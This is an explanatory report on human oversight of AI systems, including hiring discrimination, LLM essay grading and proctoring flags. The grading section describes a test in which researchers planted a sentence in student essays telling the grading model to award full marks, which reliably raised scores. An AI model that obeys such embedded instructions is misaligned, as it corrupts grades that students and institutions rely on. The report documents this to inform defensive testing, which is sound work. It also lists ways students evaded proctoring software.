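Reviewers can override a system often and still leave its worst fault uncorrected. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether people correct an AI that discriminates. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, they recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who each chose between two applicants for a job or a loan twelve times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had done well.

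One group of professionals decided without AI. Another saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. A third saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans, and the researchers told this group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the two AIs equally often. Without AI, they favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they favoured men. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair AI did not remove the nationality bias.

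However, the professionals didn't follow either AI closely. Even when the AI's recommendation clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. In signal detection terms, the professionals had a low threshold and very little sensitivity to discrimination, so they rejected many recommendations but weren't especially likely to reject the discriminatory ones.

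The payment scheme probably contributed to this. It rewarded professionals for picking strong performers but not for being fair, and they would generally have earned more by following either AI every time. The experiment shows what people do when nobody is explicitly asked to correct discrimination, as may be the case in many workplaces. Its results might not apply to an exam board that asks reviewers to look for bias and shows them results for whole groups.

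The researchers also interviewed 13 of the professionals, who saw themselves as representing their employer and didn't want to challenge its guidelines. They asked for clearer advice on when to override the system, and complained that they never found out whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's summary of the study, concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. Few comparable studies exist. Kaya and Bogers (2026) note that studies comparing the fairness of people, AI and the two together are still scarce in hiring, a field with far more research on algorithmic fairness than on checking it.

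### When the reviewer is better than the system

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and AI performed separately and together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as in most reviews of AI marks.

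On average, combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The difference was small, with a Hedges' g of −0.23, which measures the gap in standard deviations. The combinations did better than people working alone, by 0.64. An average reviewer therefore produces better results with an AI tool than without it, but someone who knew whether the reviewer or the tool was better could have done better still by using only that one.

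This average conceals a sharp split. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both of them, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with one set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
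| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

These results suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In the hotel task, people did barely better than a coin toss, so they had little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject. An experienced historian checking marks for history essays may resemble the bird spotters. A new teaching assistant checking the same marks may be closer to the hotel group, although that depends on how good the tool is.

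The analysis covers experiments from before mid-2023, and AI systems have improved much since then. If the pattern holds, human changes should lower accuracy more often as AI improves. But Vaccaro and colleagues found enormous variation between experiments, much of it unexplained, so the averages don't reliably predict how a particular marking team will perform. Most of the tasks also had a correct answer, which essay questions often lack.

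Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment with professional radiologists. Showing them an AI's predictions didn't improve their performance on average, but giving them contextual information about the case did. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own information, when the two partly overlap. A marker can make the same mistake if she treats a grading tool's high score as independent confirmation of her own when both scores reflect the essay's fluency.

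Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless people can correct these mistakes, it is best to give each case to either a person or the AI, and rarely to a person with AI help. Similarly, the Texas scoring engine passes low-confidence answers to human scorers. In Europe, Article 22 of the GDPR limits this approach for marks with significant consequences.

The radiologists relied too little on AI, while the people in Vicente and Matute's experiment relied on it too much. One person can make both mistakes. The reviewer of the 1,000 marks accepted 48 wrong marks and rejected 28 right ones.

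### Can reviewers do better?

These experiments seem to strengthen Ben Green's argument that people can't perform the oversight that policies demand and so lend legitimacy to faulty algorithms. If a lecturer has approved 200 marks, the university can tell students that a person checked each one, and students may then trust the marks more than they should. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* also raises this danger. A reviewer who works through scripts one at a time is also poorly placed to notice that a tool scores second-language writers three marks too low, which supports Green's view that institutions should be the main safeguard.

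But people can sometimes correct a system's errors. The bird spotters improved on the AI by 17 percentage points. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine that is generally pessimistic about oversight mentions child welfare experts who corrected bad advice from an algorithm. Green's critics can also point out that AI-assisted people usually outperform unassisted ones, so imperfect review may still give students better marks than they got before.

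A more hopeful view is that review works if people form their own judgement first, get proper training and receive feedback. The evidence is strongest for forming an independent judgement first. In Vicente and Matute's experiment, people who never saw the AI's answer made about an eighth as many errors on the difficult samples as those who did. However, they didn't later compare their answers with the AI's. A lecturer who marks an essay herself can still abandon a correct mark after seeing the tool's, which *Stuck on Suggestions* counts as automation bias.

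The evidence on training is mixed, and most of it concerns warnings. In their first experiment, Vicente and Matute found that people followed fewer bad recommendations when told the AI was wrong 20% of the time than when told it was right 80% of the time. In the second, a general warning cut errors on the misleading samples from roughly 30% to 17%. In the third, the warning barely helped while the AI was on.

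The warning had a clearer benefit after the researchers switched the AI off. People who had used it without a warning then got 24% of the same kind of sample wrong, while those who had read the warning got 15% wrong and those who had never used the AI got 6% wrong. A marker who spends a year with a biased tool may therefore carry its bias into her own marking, including any independent first marks her university uses to check the tool.

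A course with practice scripts could well help reviewers more than a warning that takes a few seconds to read. Explanations, another popular remedy, have helped less than people hoped. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence levels made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. The Parliament Magazine piece describes an experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

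Reviewers can miss a system's errors even when they get feedback. DHInsights reports on a study by Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues in which an AI wrongly sorted fictitious patients into those who were more and less sensitive to a treatment. Doctors could see how each patient fared, which was enough to show that the sorting was wrong, but they didn't correct it. In one of the two experiments, they also failed to notice that the treatment had no effect. They did no better than members of the public had done in an earlier study.

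Those doctors had to infer the error from a pattern across many patients, much as a tutor must when watching which students on a risk list eventually pass. A marker can get more direct feedback, such as a note that she accepted a 58 for an essay that deserved 66. Placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, among her cases would make such notes possible. This feedback may work better because she doesn't have to infer anything, but neither the doctors' experiments nor the one in The Parliament Magazine tested it.

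Walter (2023) takes a position between Green and the optimists, arguing that institutions should rely on human overseers only in the particular cases where they have proved effective at preventing harm. This fits the evidence better than trusting or dismissing reviewers in general, because the same arrangement can improve results with birds and worsen them with hotel reviews. The rule is also demanding. The reviewer who changed 60 of the 1,000 marks would look diligent to almost any inspector, but a university that compared her results with the tool's would find only about four fewer errors.

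## How should people check automated grades?

For marks that count, a lecturer should usually mark the work before she sees the AI's mark, then use the AI as a second marker. This gives up most of the potential time saving. The faster arrangements all require someone to find the tool's wrong marks without marking everything. Recent tests suggest this is hard, because some of the least accurate marks look ordinary.

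### From script to proposed mark

Most new grading tools use a large language model, the technology behind chatbots. The tool combines the student's script, the question and the rubric into written instructions for the model, called the prompt. It may add sample answers that people have already marked. The model then returns a mark, usually with comments.

Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) tried this on Estonia's national essay exam in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*. They used 1,545 essays from trial exams in 2024, about half by year 9 pupils and half by year 12 pupils. The rubric had nine categories, such as argumentation, vocabulary and punctuation, each worth up to three points. The researchers submitted every essay nine times, once per category, so that a poor score in one wouldn't affect the others. Each prompt explained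 the task, described what earned zero, one, two or three points, and told the model to give its reasoning before the score.

A prompt can also be very short. Fox, Samra and Jung (2026), in *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark*, gave the model the question, the mark scheme and the pupil's answer, with a one-line instruction to return a whole number. For handwritten answers, the model got a picture of the page and had to read the handwriting itself.

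The computing for automated grading costs very little. Karjus and colleagues paid about $20 to grade all 781 year 9 essays with GPT-4.1, which is less than three cents an essay. Fox and colleagues put the cost of marking 1,000 papers at between $1 and $120, depending on the model. Almost all the cost of a careful system therefore comes from the time people spend checking the grades.

Ordinary software can do the mechanical part of that checking. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with 19 US teachers in which a tool scored some students out of 20 and others out of 10 on an assessment that the teacher had set at 10 points. A simple program can catch that inconsistency. Nagl recommends that a program also add up the points, since language models make mistakes when adding, and confirm that any passage the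 model quotes is in the script. Only a person can judge whether the passage deserves the points.

Students can also put instructions for the grading model in their essays. Karjus and colleagues took 100 essays and added to each a sentence telling the model to award full marks. Scores rose by an average of 6.4 points out of 27, and every essay gained at least two. Their prompt had no protection against such instructions, but a protected prompt may not be enough. Nagl cites research in which such instructions succeeded in an average of 57% of attempts across several rubric-based graders.

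The comments need checking too. Teachers in the US pilot liked them as a first draft but distrusted the scores, and one said students were confused by warm praise next to a low score. Of the 13 teachers who completed a survey, 18% said the feedback was incorrect or misleading and 24% called it vague or unhelpful. A mismatch between the comments and the score is worth looking for because a lecturer can spot it in seconds and it gives her a reason to read the essay.

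Older scoring models measure features of the text, such as the share of rare words, and learn from human-marked essays which features go with high scores. Karjus and colleagues built one with 108 features for the five categories that concern language. It did at least as well as the language models, but they had to choose whole-number scores while it could give scores such as 1.7, which made its errors look smaller.

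Older grading models need a large set of human marks before they can grade anything, so their owners have something to test them against, but a lecturer can start using a language model without any human marks to compare its grades with.

### What a kappa score measures

Studies of grading usually report agreement as quadratic weighted kappa, written κ. A value of 1 means identical grades, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The formula is:

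κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) ÷ (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²

Oᵢⱼ is the number of scripts to which the person gave grade i and the AI gave grade j. Eᵢⱼ is the number expected if both markers kept their overall mix of grades but assigned them at random. The weight w makes larger disagreements count for more, so a script counts once if the markers are one grade apart and four times if they are two grades apart.

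Suppose that a lecturer and an AI tool both grade 100 essays:

| | AI: fail | AI: pass | AI: distinction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecturer: fail | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Lecturer: pass | 0 | 56 | 4 | 60 |
| Lecturer: distinction | 0 | 4 | 26 | 30 |
| Total | 5 | 65 | 30 | 100 |

They disagree on 13 essays, always by one grade, so the top of the fraction is 13. The bottom uses the number of essays expected in each cell by chance, which is the row total times the column total, divided by 100. By chance, 47 essays would be one grade apart and 4.5 would be two grades apart. A two-grade gap counts four times as much as a one-grade gap, so the bottom is 47 + (4 × 4.5) = 65. Kappa is therefore 1 − 13/65, or 0.80.

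On the scale that Fox and colleagues use, 0.80 is the top of "substantial" agreement, and anything higher is "almost perfect". Yet the AI has passed five of the ten students who should have failed. Ten students have little effect on an average over 100.

Kappa also doesn't reflect who wrote the essays. If second-language writers wrote all four of the distinction essays that the AI marked down to a pass, κ would still be 0.80, even if those were the only distinctions that second-language writers earned. A university choosing a tool should therefore ask for the share of failing scripts that the tool passes, the share of passing scripts that it fails, and the average error for each group of students. The university should also ask how well two human markers agree on the same scripts, since no tool can be expected to match a standard that markers don't agree on.

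### Psychology assignments from three universities

The most detailed recent test of university marking is *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026). Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues gave GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash 761 psychology assignments that had counted towards degrees at three English universities. They tried 27 prompts on a fifth of the assignments, chose the best prompt for each model, and tested it on the other 608. None of the prompts included sample answers.

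The table compares a weighted average of the three models' marks with the human marks. At each university, this average did about as well as the best single model.

| University | Assignments tested | Average gap, in marks out of 100 | Same degree class | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 106 | 5.2 | 63% | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 138 | 5.2 | 53% | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 364 | 8.3 | 35% | 0.34 |

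The models bunched their marks around 60. When people marked two assignments ten marks apart, the models marked them only about three apart. The models gave about 12 marks more than people did to assignments that people had marked below 50, and about 12 fewer to First-class assignments (70 or above). British universities fail undergraduate work below 40, so a script that deserves 35 could easily get a comfortable pass.

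Some of this bunching would appear with a second human marker too. An essay that gets 75 from one lecturer has probably had some luck, so another lecturer would on average give it a little less. If two lecturers' marks have the same spread and a correlation of 0.6, essays that one marks ten apart will be about six apart in the other's marks. Corsi and colleagues cite correlations between human markers from 0.47 to 0.93. They had only one agreed human mark for each assignment, so they couldn't measure the effect directly. The models' three-mark difference is still well below what most human pairs would produce, but the tool doesn't cause the whole 12-mark gap.

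Several obvious remedies failed. Neither telling the models to resist bunching nor giving them the university's full rubric improved any of them, and the rubric made Gemini's marks worse by 1.3 points on average. Combining the models didn't remove the bunching, because all three erred in the same direction on 63% of the assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors had been independent. Stretching the marks back out magnified every individual mistake, so the average error rose slightly even though κ for Claude rose from 0.39 to 0.49, an increase that a supplier could truthfully advertise.

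The OpRaise team's report for universities, *AI in University Assessment*, concludes that none of the three models is "good enough" yet. Deborah Talmi, the psychologist who leads the project, told the University of Cambridge (2026) that relying heavily on current models would make grades more alike and underestimate brilliance.

### GCSE answers and Estonian essays

Fox and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion about school exams. They used 32,534 answers to mock GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take at about 16. Two examiners had marked each answer independently. In English, the best model's agreement with the two examiners averaged a κ of 0.75, compared with 0.65 between the examiners themselves. The figures were 0.86 and 0.84 in maths, and 0.74 and 0.69 in science.

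All three researchers work for Medly AI, the company whose mock exams supplied the answers. They also picked the best model for each subject after seeing the results, which makes the models look better in the comparison, and the English figures come from only eight questions. The result still deserves some weight because the dataset is large and has the second human mark that the university study lacked.

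The mark schemes may explain part of the difference. For example, the scheme for a maths question on the highest common factor of 84 and 126 gives one mark for a correct method and one for the answer, 42. University rubrics describe a good essay in general terms. Nagl finds that writing a rubric for the particular task is the most effective way to bring AI marks closer to human ones, which could also explain why the universities' general rubrics didn't help. But this can't be the whole explanation, since the GCSE English essays had fairly general criteria too. Fox and colleagues also tested newer models, including GPT-5.5.

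The Estonian results are mixed and come from models that are now old. For the year 9 essays, GPT-4o was off by an average of 2.7 points out of 27. For year 12, GPT-4.1 gave pupils 4.7 points more than the human assessors did, and a stricter prompt reduced this only to 4.3. A table in the paper by Karjus and colleagues shows that, depending on the model, 46% to 68% of the AI scores were within the human range for year 9 and 36% to 55% for year 12. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that the scores always stayed within that range. The range is also generous, because it runs from the lower human score in every category to the higher one.

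Human marking of the real Estonian exam is an imperfect standard. Two assessors mark each year 12 essay without seeing each other's scores, and a third steps in if their scores differ by more than 30%. In 2024 this happened with 8.5% of 7,672 essays, and 60% of the 96 appeals led to a higher score.

A department can't assume that its tool will mark too high or that it will mark too low. The three models in the university study marked a little too low on average, while Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) reports on research in which AI tools typically marked too high.

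### Second-language writers

An AI marker can treat groups differently even when names are taken off scripts. Corsi and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI scores varied with the writer's gender, race and first language. Models can infer all three from the writing, and the bias was strongest when the inference was correct.

The researchers' results suggest one way second-language writers could lose marks. They measured 33 features of each assignment, such as sentence complexity and variety of vocabulary. Human marks were reliably related to five of these features, and the models' combined marks to 20. According to OpRaise, the models gave higher marks for longer essays, more complex sentences and a wider range of words. A student who makes a good argument in short, plain sentences might therefore get a lower mark from an AI marker than from a lecturer.

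The pattern varied by university. At Cambridge and Manchester Metropolitan, AI marks were more closely related than human marks to most of the features, but at Nottingham this was true of only 14. A tool that seems fair at one university may therefore not be fair at another. Human markers aren't neutral either. Nagl cites evidence that grades in German state law exams differ by gender and by the origin of the candidate's name. A tool trained on past marks, or judged only by how well it matches them, can carry those differences forward.

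### Asking the same model twice

In the university study, the models were quite consistent when Corsi and colleagues had them mark 165 assignments five times each. The least stable model moved about 13% of the assignments into a different degree class, and the most stable moved fewer than 1%. The researchers chose the setting that minimises random variation. Someone using an ordinary chat window usually can't do that, and many lecturers have noticed that a chatbot gives different answers to the same question.

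This consistency makes it harder to find errors by running the tool again. If a model gives a First-class essay 62 five times in a row, the repetition only makes the wrong mark look more reliable.

Changing the prompt or the model can matter more than repetition. Gemini's typical error ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 marks depending on which of the 27 prompts it was given, while GPT's hardly changed. Nagl cites research in which model updates changed an AI judge's severity by as much as 133 points out of 1,000. A university should therefore choose the prompt and model version before it starts marking an exam and keep both until it finishes. Otherwise, students marked later may be graded more harshly or leniently than those marked earlier.

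### Four ways to divide the work

The table compares four workflows for the 200 essays that Ruth, Imran and Helen had to mark. It allows six minutes to read an essay once and leaves out the time for writing comments.

| Workflow | Staff time | What it catches | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI marks and a person approves | 1 hour at 18 seconds an essay, 5 hours at 90 seconds, 20 hours with full reading | Blank pages, absurd marks, comments that contradict the mark | Plausible wrong marks, bias against a group |
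| A person marks blind and AI is the second marker | 20 hours, plus rereading where the two differ | Slips by the marker, scripts that deserve another look | Errors that the person and the AI share |
| AI marks and uncertain cases go to people | 5 hours if a quarter go to people, 14 hours if 70% do | Unusual or borderline scripts that the tool detects | Confident mistakes |
| AI marks and a sample is re-marked | 2 hours for a 10% sample | Faults that affect many scripts | Most individual errors outside the sample |

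#### Approving the AI's marks

This is the easiest workflow to introduce, but probably also the easiest to do badly. A lecturer who is short of time looks for marks that seem odd, such as a zero or a 95. But the models in the university study tended to give middling marks to unusually good or bad work. A brilliant essay with a 63 doesn't stand out on a list, and neither does a failing one with a 52. She has to read the essays to find these errors, and by then she has seen the AI's marks, which can anchor her own judgement. Reading every essay properly would also use up most of the time the tool was supposed to save.

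Evidence from practice supports this. Jisc, which supports UK colleges and universities with digital technology, was running three pilots of AI marking tools in October 2025, according to its *EduMark AI* (2025). Staff from 38 institutions took part in its marking pilots, using Graide, Keath and TeacherMatic. FE News' *New findings from Jisc highlight the benefits of a Collaborative Approach* reports that staff found it hard to keep a person properly involved. They got better results with parallel marking, in which a person and the tool both mark the work. These are early impressions without published error rates. The companies that make the tools took part, but they had no obvious reason to want that finding.

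Approval is easier to defend for formative work, which the Jisc participants considered the most effective and lowest-risk use. If the AI's comment on a draft is wrong, no grade depends on it and the student can ask about it later.

#### Marking first, then comparing

Helen records her marks before the software shows her the AI's, so the AI can't influence her first judgement. Any bias the AI has against a group does harm only if she changes her marks because of it. Karjus and colleagues suggest a version of this for national exams, in which the AI replaces one of the two human assessors and a human moderator settles large differences between their marks.

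Whether this saves money depends on how many markers the current rules require. An exam board that already pays two people to mark every essay could save half of its marking time, minus the time spent on moderation. A department whose lecturers mark alone saves no marking time but gets a second opinion for a few dollars. It might recover some time if the tool turns Helen's brief notes into full comments, which OpRaise lists as a possible use.

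There is some evidence that the second opinion is useful. Nagl describes a study of 205 scripts from US law school exams in which researchers reviewed the largest differences between the professor's grades and the AI's, and found errors by both.

The rule for choosing which essays to reread should take into account that the AI bunches its marks. Suppose the university asks Helen to reread every essay on which she and the AI are at least ten marks apart. If its tool behaves like the models in the university study, she will have to reread many of her Firsts, because the AI gives so few high marks. She would spend her rereading time on essays she had probably marked correctly, and she would be under pressure to lower those marks.

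A better rule is to compare the AI's mark with the mark it usually gives essays Helen puts at the same level. If the AI usually gives about 63 to essays she marks at 75, a 63 for one of those essays needs no attention, but a 50 does. The university can work out the AI's usual marks once Helen has marked the whole batch.

It should never simply average the two marks. A 75 from Helen and a 63 from the AI would become a 69, and the student would lose a First because of a known fault in the tool. Another reading of the essay is safer, ideally by a colleague who doesn't know either mark.

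Errors that Helen shares with the AI will still go undetected. If both give high marks to fluent prose with little substance, their marks will agree and nobody will review the work again. The same applies to any habits she has picked up from the tool.

#### Sending uncertain scripts to people

Texas uses this workflow, which is attractive because it directs human time to where it seems most useful. It works only if the tool's uncertainty predicts its errors well. That seems to be true of the Texas engine, which was trained on human-scored answers.

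An off-the-shelf language model has no equally good signal. Corsi and colleagues asked each model how confident it was in each mark, and found the answers so uninformative that they left them out of the analysis. Agreement between models is no better a guide. The three models agreed with one another most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed least with people. Running a model again doesn't help much either, because it usually repeats a wrong mark.

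Sending every script near the pass mark to a person is sensible but misses the worst cases. The software uses the AI's mark to decide which scripts are near the boundary, so if the pass mark is 40, a failing script that the AI has marked at 52 won't be checked. Nagl describes an extreme example from Poland, where an AI judge gave between 85 and 90 points out of 100 to three legal exam answers written by other models. The exam committee had failed all three for fundamental errors, giving them between 8 and 37.

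Nagl suggests more signals: answers that take an approach the rubric didn't foresee, answers that contradict themselves, and criteria that the model couldn't apply. These would catch some errors that a confidence score misses, but people would have more to read, and automated grading can end up saving little work. On one calculus exam, people had to grade about 70% of the items before the results were as accurate as human marking. Article 22 of the GDPR also restricts this workflow.

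#### Re-marking a sample

Re-marking a sample of scripts can show how to correct every student's mark, as long as the people re-marking them don't see the AI's marks. In the university study, Claude marked about four points too low overall. When the researchers added 3.9 points to all its marks, its average error fell from 7.4 to 6.7. Adding the same number to every mark can't undo the bunching of marks, so people would have to mark the best and worst scripts themselves.

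Rare errors are harder to find. If ten of the 200 essays deserve to fail and the AI has passed five of them, a random sample of 20 has about a 40% chance of including at least one of those five. Even then, the marker could mistake the wrong grade for an ordinary difference of opinion, as may have happened with the faulty scores in Massachusetts.

The university is more likely to find errors if it adds scripts to the random sample, such as those from students whose AI mark is far from their usual level. These extra scripts help to find errors but not to estimate how common errors are, so the university should analyse them separately. OpRaise includes sampling among its scenarios for AI as the main marker, a role it describes as acceptable only once the systems improve.

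### Which workflow to use

For university essays that count towards a degree, the current evidence favours having a person mark each essay before seeing the AI's mark. The AI's errors are too large, and too hard to spot from its marks alone, for it to be safe to approve its marks or check only a sample. A department without enough staff time for this would do better to set fewer assessed essays than to approve marks it hasn't checked.

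Short answers with a tight mark scheme may need less human marking. If the results of Fox and colleagues hold up in independent tests, an exam board could reasonably let AI mark simple maths answers, where the law allows it, and have people mark a sample and anything unusual. The same board might still want two people to mark each English essay, because agreement between examiners is only κ = 0.65 and a model could easily agree with both of them on the wrong mark.

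An institution should test the tool on its own scripts before using it, as OpRaise recommends. The test needs more scripts than most departments would expect, and a lecturer learns very little by trying a tool on 30 essays. Corsi and colleagues tried to find the best prompt for each university, using 27 to 87 assignments from each, and the results were so unstable that they may have been due to chance.

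At least two people should mark the test scripts independently, so that the institution knows how much its own markers disagree. The institution must measure the prompt's accuracy on scripts it did not use to choose the prompt. If the tool will mark new exams every year, the test should include questions that were not used to set up the tool.

Nagl also recommends testing the tool on some tricky scripts that people already know how to grade. An empty answer, an off-topic one and a copy of the question should all score close to zero. Adding padding or an instruction to the model shouldn't raise a real answer's mark. A good answer shouldn't lose marks for reaching its conclusion in an unexpected way. This takes an afternoon and can rule out a bad tool before anyone spends weeks on a larger test.

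The institution has to repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model, so it must keep producing independent human marks. OpRaise warns that this may become difficult once a university has moved staff and money elsewhere. A department that has cut its marking hours may later have nobody with time to mark the scripts needed to check whether the tool still works.

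## How should people check proctoring flags?

The reviewer of a proctoring flag usually has only a laptop camera recording, which may not show what the student was doing with her hands. The reviewer should therefore treat the flag as a reason to look into the exam sitting, never as a finding that the student cheated. When cheating is rare, most flags are false, and the few published tests suggest that the software also misses many students who cheat.

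### From the identity check to the misconduct panel

*Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams* (Kwapisz, Ackerman and colleagues, 2025) divides remote proctoring into three types. In live proctoring, a person watches students during the exam. In recorded proctoring, a person reviews the video and logs afterwards. In automated proctoring, software flags suspicious events for a person to review.

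A remote exam usually begins with an identity check. The student shows an ID card to her webcam, and software or a person compares it with her face. She may then have to turn the camera around the room to show that nobody is helping her. Both checks can fail. Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues tested Proctorio, a widely used tool, at the University of Twente in the Netherlands (*On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio*). Their reviewers sometimes couldn't recognise a student from the ID picture, and students moved the camera too fast or didn't show their desks.

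During the exam, the software records the camera, microphone, screen, keystrokes and mouse movements. It looks for events such as a second face, an empty chair, a voice or a switch to another window. Proctorio also compares each student with the rest of the group, so a student who scrolls far more than her classmates can count as abnormal.

The software then turns these events into a score. Proctorio's suspicion level runs from 0 to 100. By default, scores up to 35 are low and scores of 60 or more are high. The teacher chooses how much each kind of behaviour counts, and can change this even after the exam, so an instructor can't interpret a score without knowing the settings. In the Twente test, one honest student's score rose from 51 to 69, or from medium to high, when the researchers gave more weight to sound.

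Several people may then handle the case:

| Person | What they see | What they may decide |
|---|---|---|
| Live proctor, if there is one | The student's camera and screen during the exam | Whether she may start, and whether to speak to her or interrupt the exam |
| Vendor's reviewer, if there is one | The recording and the flags | Whether to dismiss a flag or pass it on |
| Instructor | The score, the flagged moments, the recording and the student's answers | Whether to drop the matter or refer it |
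| Misconduct panel | The case file and the student's account | Whether she broke the rules, and the penalty |

If a university buys only the software, flags go straight to the instructor. Each reviewer mostly sees the cases that the previous stage passed on. The panel never hears about students the instructor cleared, and the instructor has little reason to open a recording the software didn't flag.

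### What share of the flags are right?

Suppose 10,000 students sit an exam and 2% of them cheat. The software flags 80% of the 200 cheats, which gives 160 true flags. It also flags 5% of the 9,800 honest students, which gives 490 false ones. Only about a quarter of the 650 flags are true.

The general formula uses p for the share of sittings that involve cheating, s for the share of those that the software flags, and f for the share of honest sittings that it flags:

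share of flags that are true = ps ÷ (ps + (1 − p)f)

Here that is 0.016 ÷ (0.016 + 0.049), or 25%.

Reviewers now look at all 650 flags. They confirm 144 of the 160 true flags (90%) and 98 of the 490 false ones (20%). This means that 98 of the 242 students they confirm as cheats, or 40%, are innocent. Another 56 students who cheated go undetected, 16 because reviewers cleared them and 40 because they were never flagged.

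The next table varies how common cheating is and how often reviewers confirm a false flag. Everything else stays the same.

| Share of sittings with cheating | True flags | False flags | Innocent share of confirmed cases | Innocent share if reviewers confirm only 5% of false flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 40 | 498 | 73% | 41% |
| 2% | 160 | 490 | 40% | 15% |
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 11% | 3% |
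| 30% | 2,400 | 350 | 3% | 1% |

Before anyone has looked at a sitting, the odds that it involved cheating are 2 to 98. The software is 16 times as likely to flag a cheat as an honest student (80% ÷ 5%), so a flag multiplies the odds by 16. The reviewer's confirmation multiplies them by another 4.5 (90% ÷ 20%). The resulting odds of about 1.5 to 1 are a poor basis for ending someone's degree. If the university wants no more than one in twenty of its confirmed cases to be innocent, its reviewers can confirm only seven of the 490 false flags, or about 1.5%.

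A second review helps only if it is independent of the first. If a panel is as accurate as the first reviewers and judges the 242 cases independently, it will uphold about 130 true cases and 20 false ones, so about 13% of the students it punishes will be innocent. If the panel defers to the first reviewers, the share of punished students who are innocent stays at 40%.

It is hard to know which row of the table applies to a real exam. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) cites a review of surveys in which 29.9% of students admitted to cheating in online exams before the pandemic, and 54.7% during it. The reviewers thought these figures were probably too low. But the surveys count students rather than sittings, so a student who cheated in one exam out of ten counts as a cheater even though she took the other nine honestly.

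Proctoring may also make its own flags weaker evidence of cheating. The more it deters students from cheating, the smaller the share of flagged students who will have cheated.

### Cheats who got through

Bergmans and colleagues paid 30 computer science students to sit a mock exam under Proctorio. They asked six to cheat in any way they liked and five to act nervously, while the other 19 behaved normally. Staff then reviewed the recordings without knowing who had been asked to do what, though they could see the scores. Proctorio flagged none of the six cheats. The reviewers caught one of them and also suspected one honest student, apparently one of the five asked to act nervously.

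Several of the students who cheated ran the exam inside a virtual machine, a program that imitates a separate computer, which left the rest of the laptop free for web searches and messages. Others held voice calls, and one used paper notes and a phone. Proctorio detected the unusual screen size that virtual machines produce, but it detected the same thing for many honest students. At the default settings, the two highest suspicion scores belonged to honest students. The researchers knew who had cheated, but when they tried to design settings that would expose each of the six, they failed for three.

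A spokesperson for Proctorio pointed reporters to other studies with larger samples from more than one discipline, according to an article quoted on downes.ca. The sample is small, and a tool that caught 40% of such cheaters would still miss all six about once in twenty tries, so the test doesn't show that Proctorio catches nobody. It does make the 80% in the worked example look very generous, at least for students like these, who were technically skilled and planned together. Less skilled students may not be much easier to catch, since an earlier, informal test at Twente found that the software could hardly ever detect ordinary cheat sheets.

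*Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (2022), a larger American study, used real exams. It examined Respondus Monitor's reports on about 357 students in four courses at the University of Louisville. The tool sorts students into high, medium and low priority for review. The researchers watched 298 of the recordings themselves and saw possible cheating in 12. The software had rated eight of those 12 students low priority, so an instructor who reviewed only the medium and high cases would have missed them.

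The software put 65 students in the medium and high groups, but only four of the 12 were among them. Some recordings were no longer available, and the researchers could see only what the camera recorded, so the true number may be higher. If the tool in the worked example also caught only a third of the cheats, 62% of the cases confirmed after the same review would involve innocent students.

### Who gets flagged

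The Louisville researchers were mainly interested in whether the software treated students with different skin tones alike. It didn't:

| | Darker skin | Medium skin | Lighter skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 41 | 187 | 129 |
| Flags per exam | 6.07 | 1.91 | 1.19 |
| Share of exam time flagged | 7.6% | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| Share of exam time with face detected | 78% | 87% | 92% |

The software flagged women with darker skin most often. The researchers found no sign that cheating differed by skin tone, although 12 possible cases are too few to support a firm conclusion. Students with darker and medium skin were slightly more often lit from behind or from the side, but this difference seemed too small to explain the gap in flags. The study covers one product as it was in autumn 2020, and the company may have improved it since. However, *Watching the watchers* (Burgess, Ginsberg and colleagues,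 2022) also found that remote exam software flagged people with certain skin tones more readily.

Reviewers can treat both groups equally and still pass this disparity on. Suppose the software in the worked example flags 5% of honest students in one group and 15% in another, and reviewers confirm 20% of the false flags in each group. They will then confirm flags against 1% of the honest students in the first group and 3% in the second.

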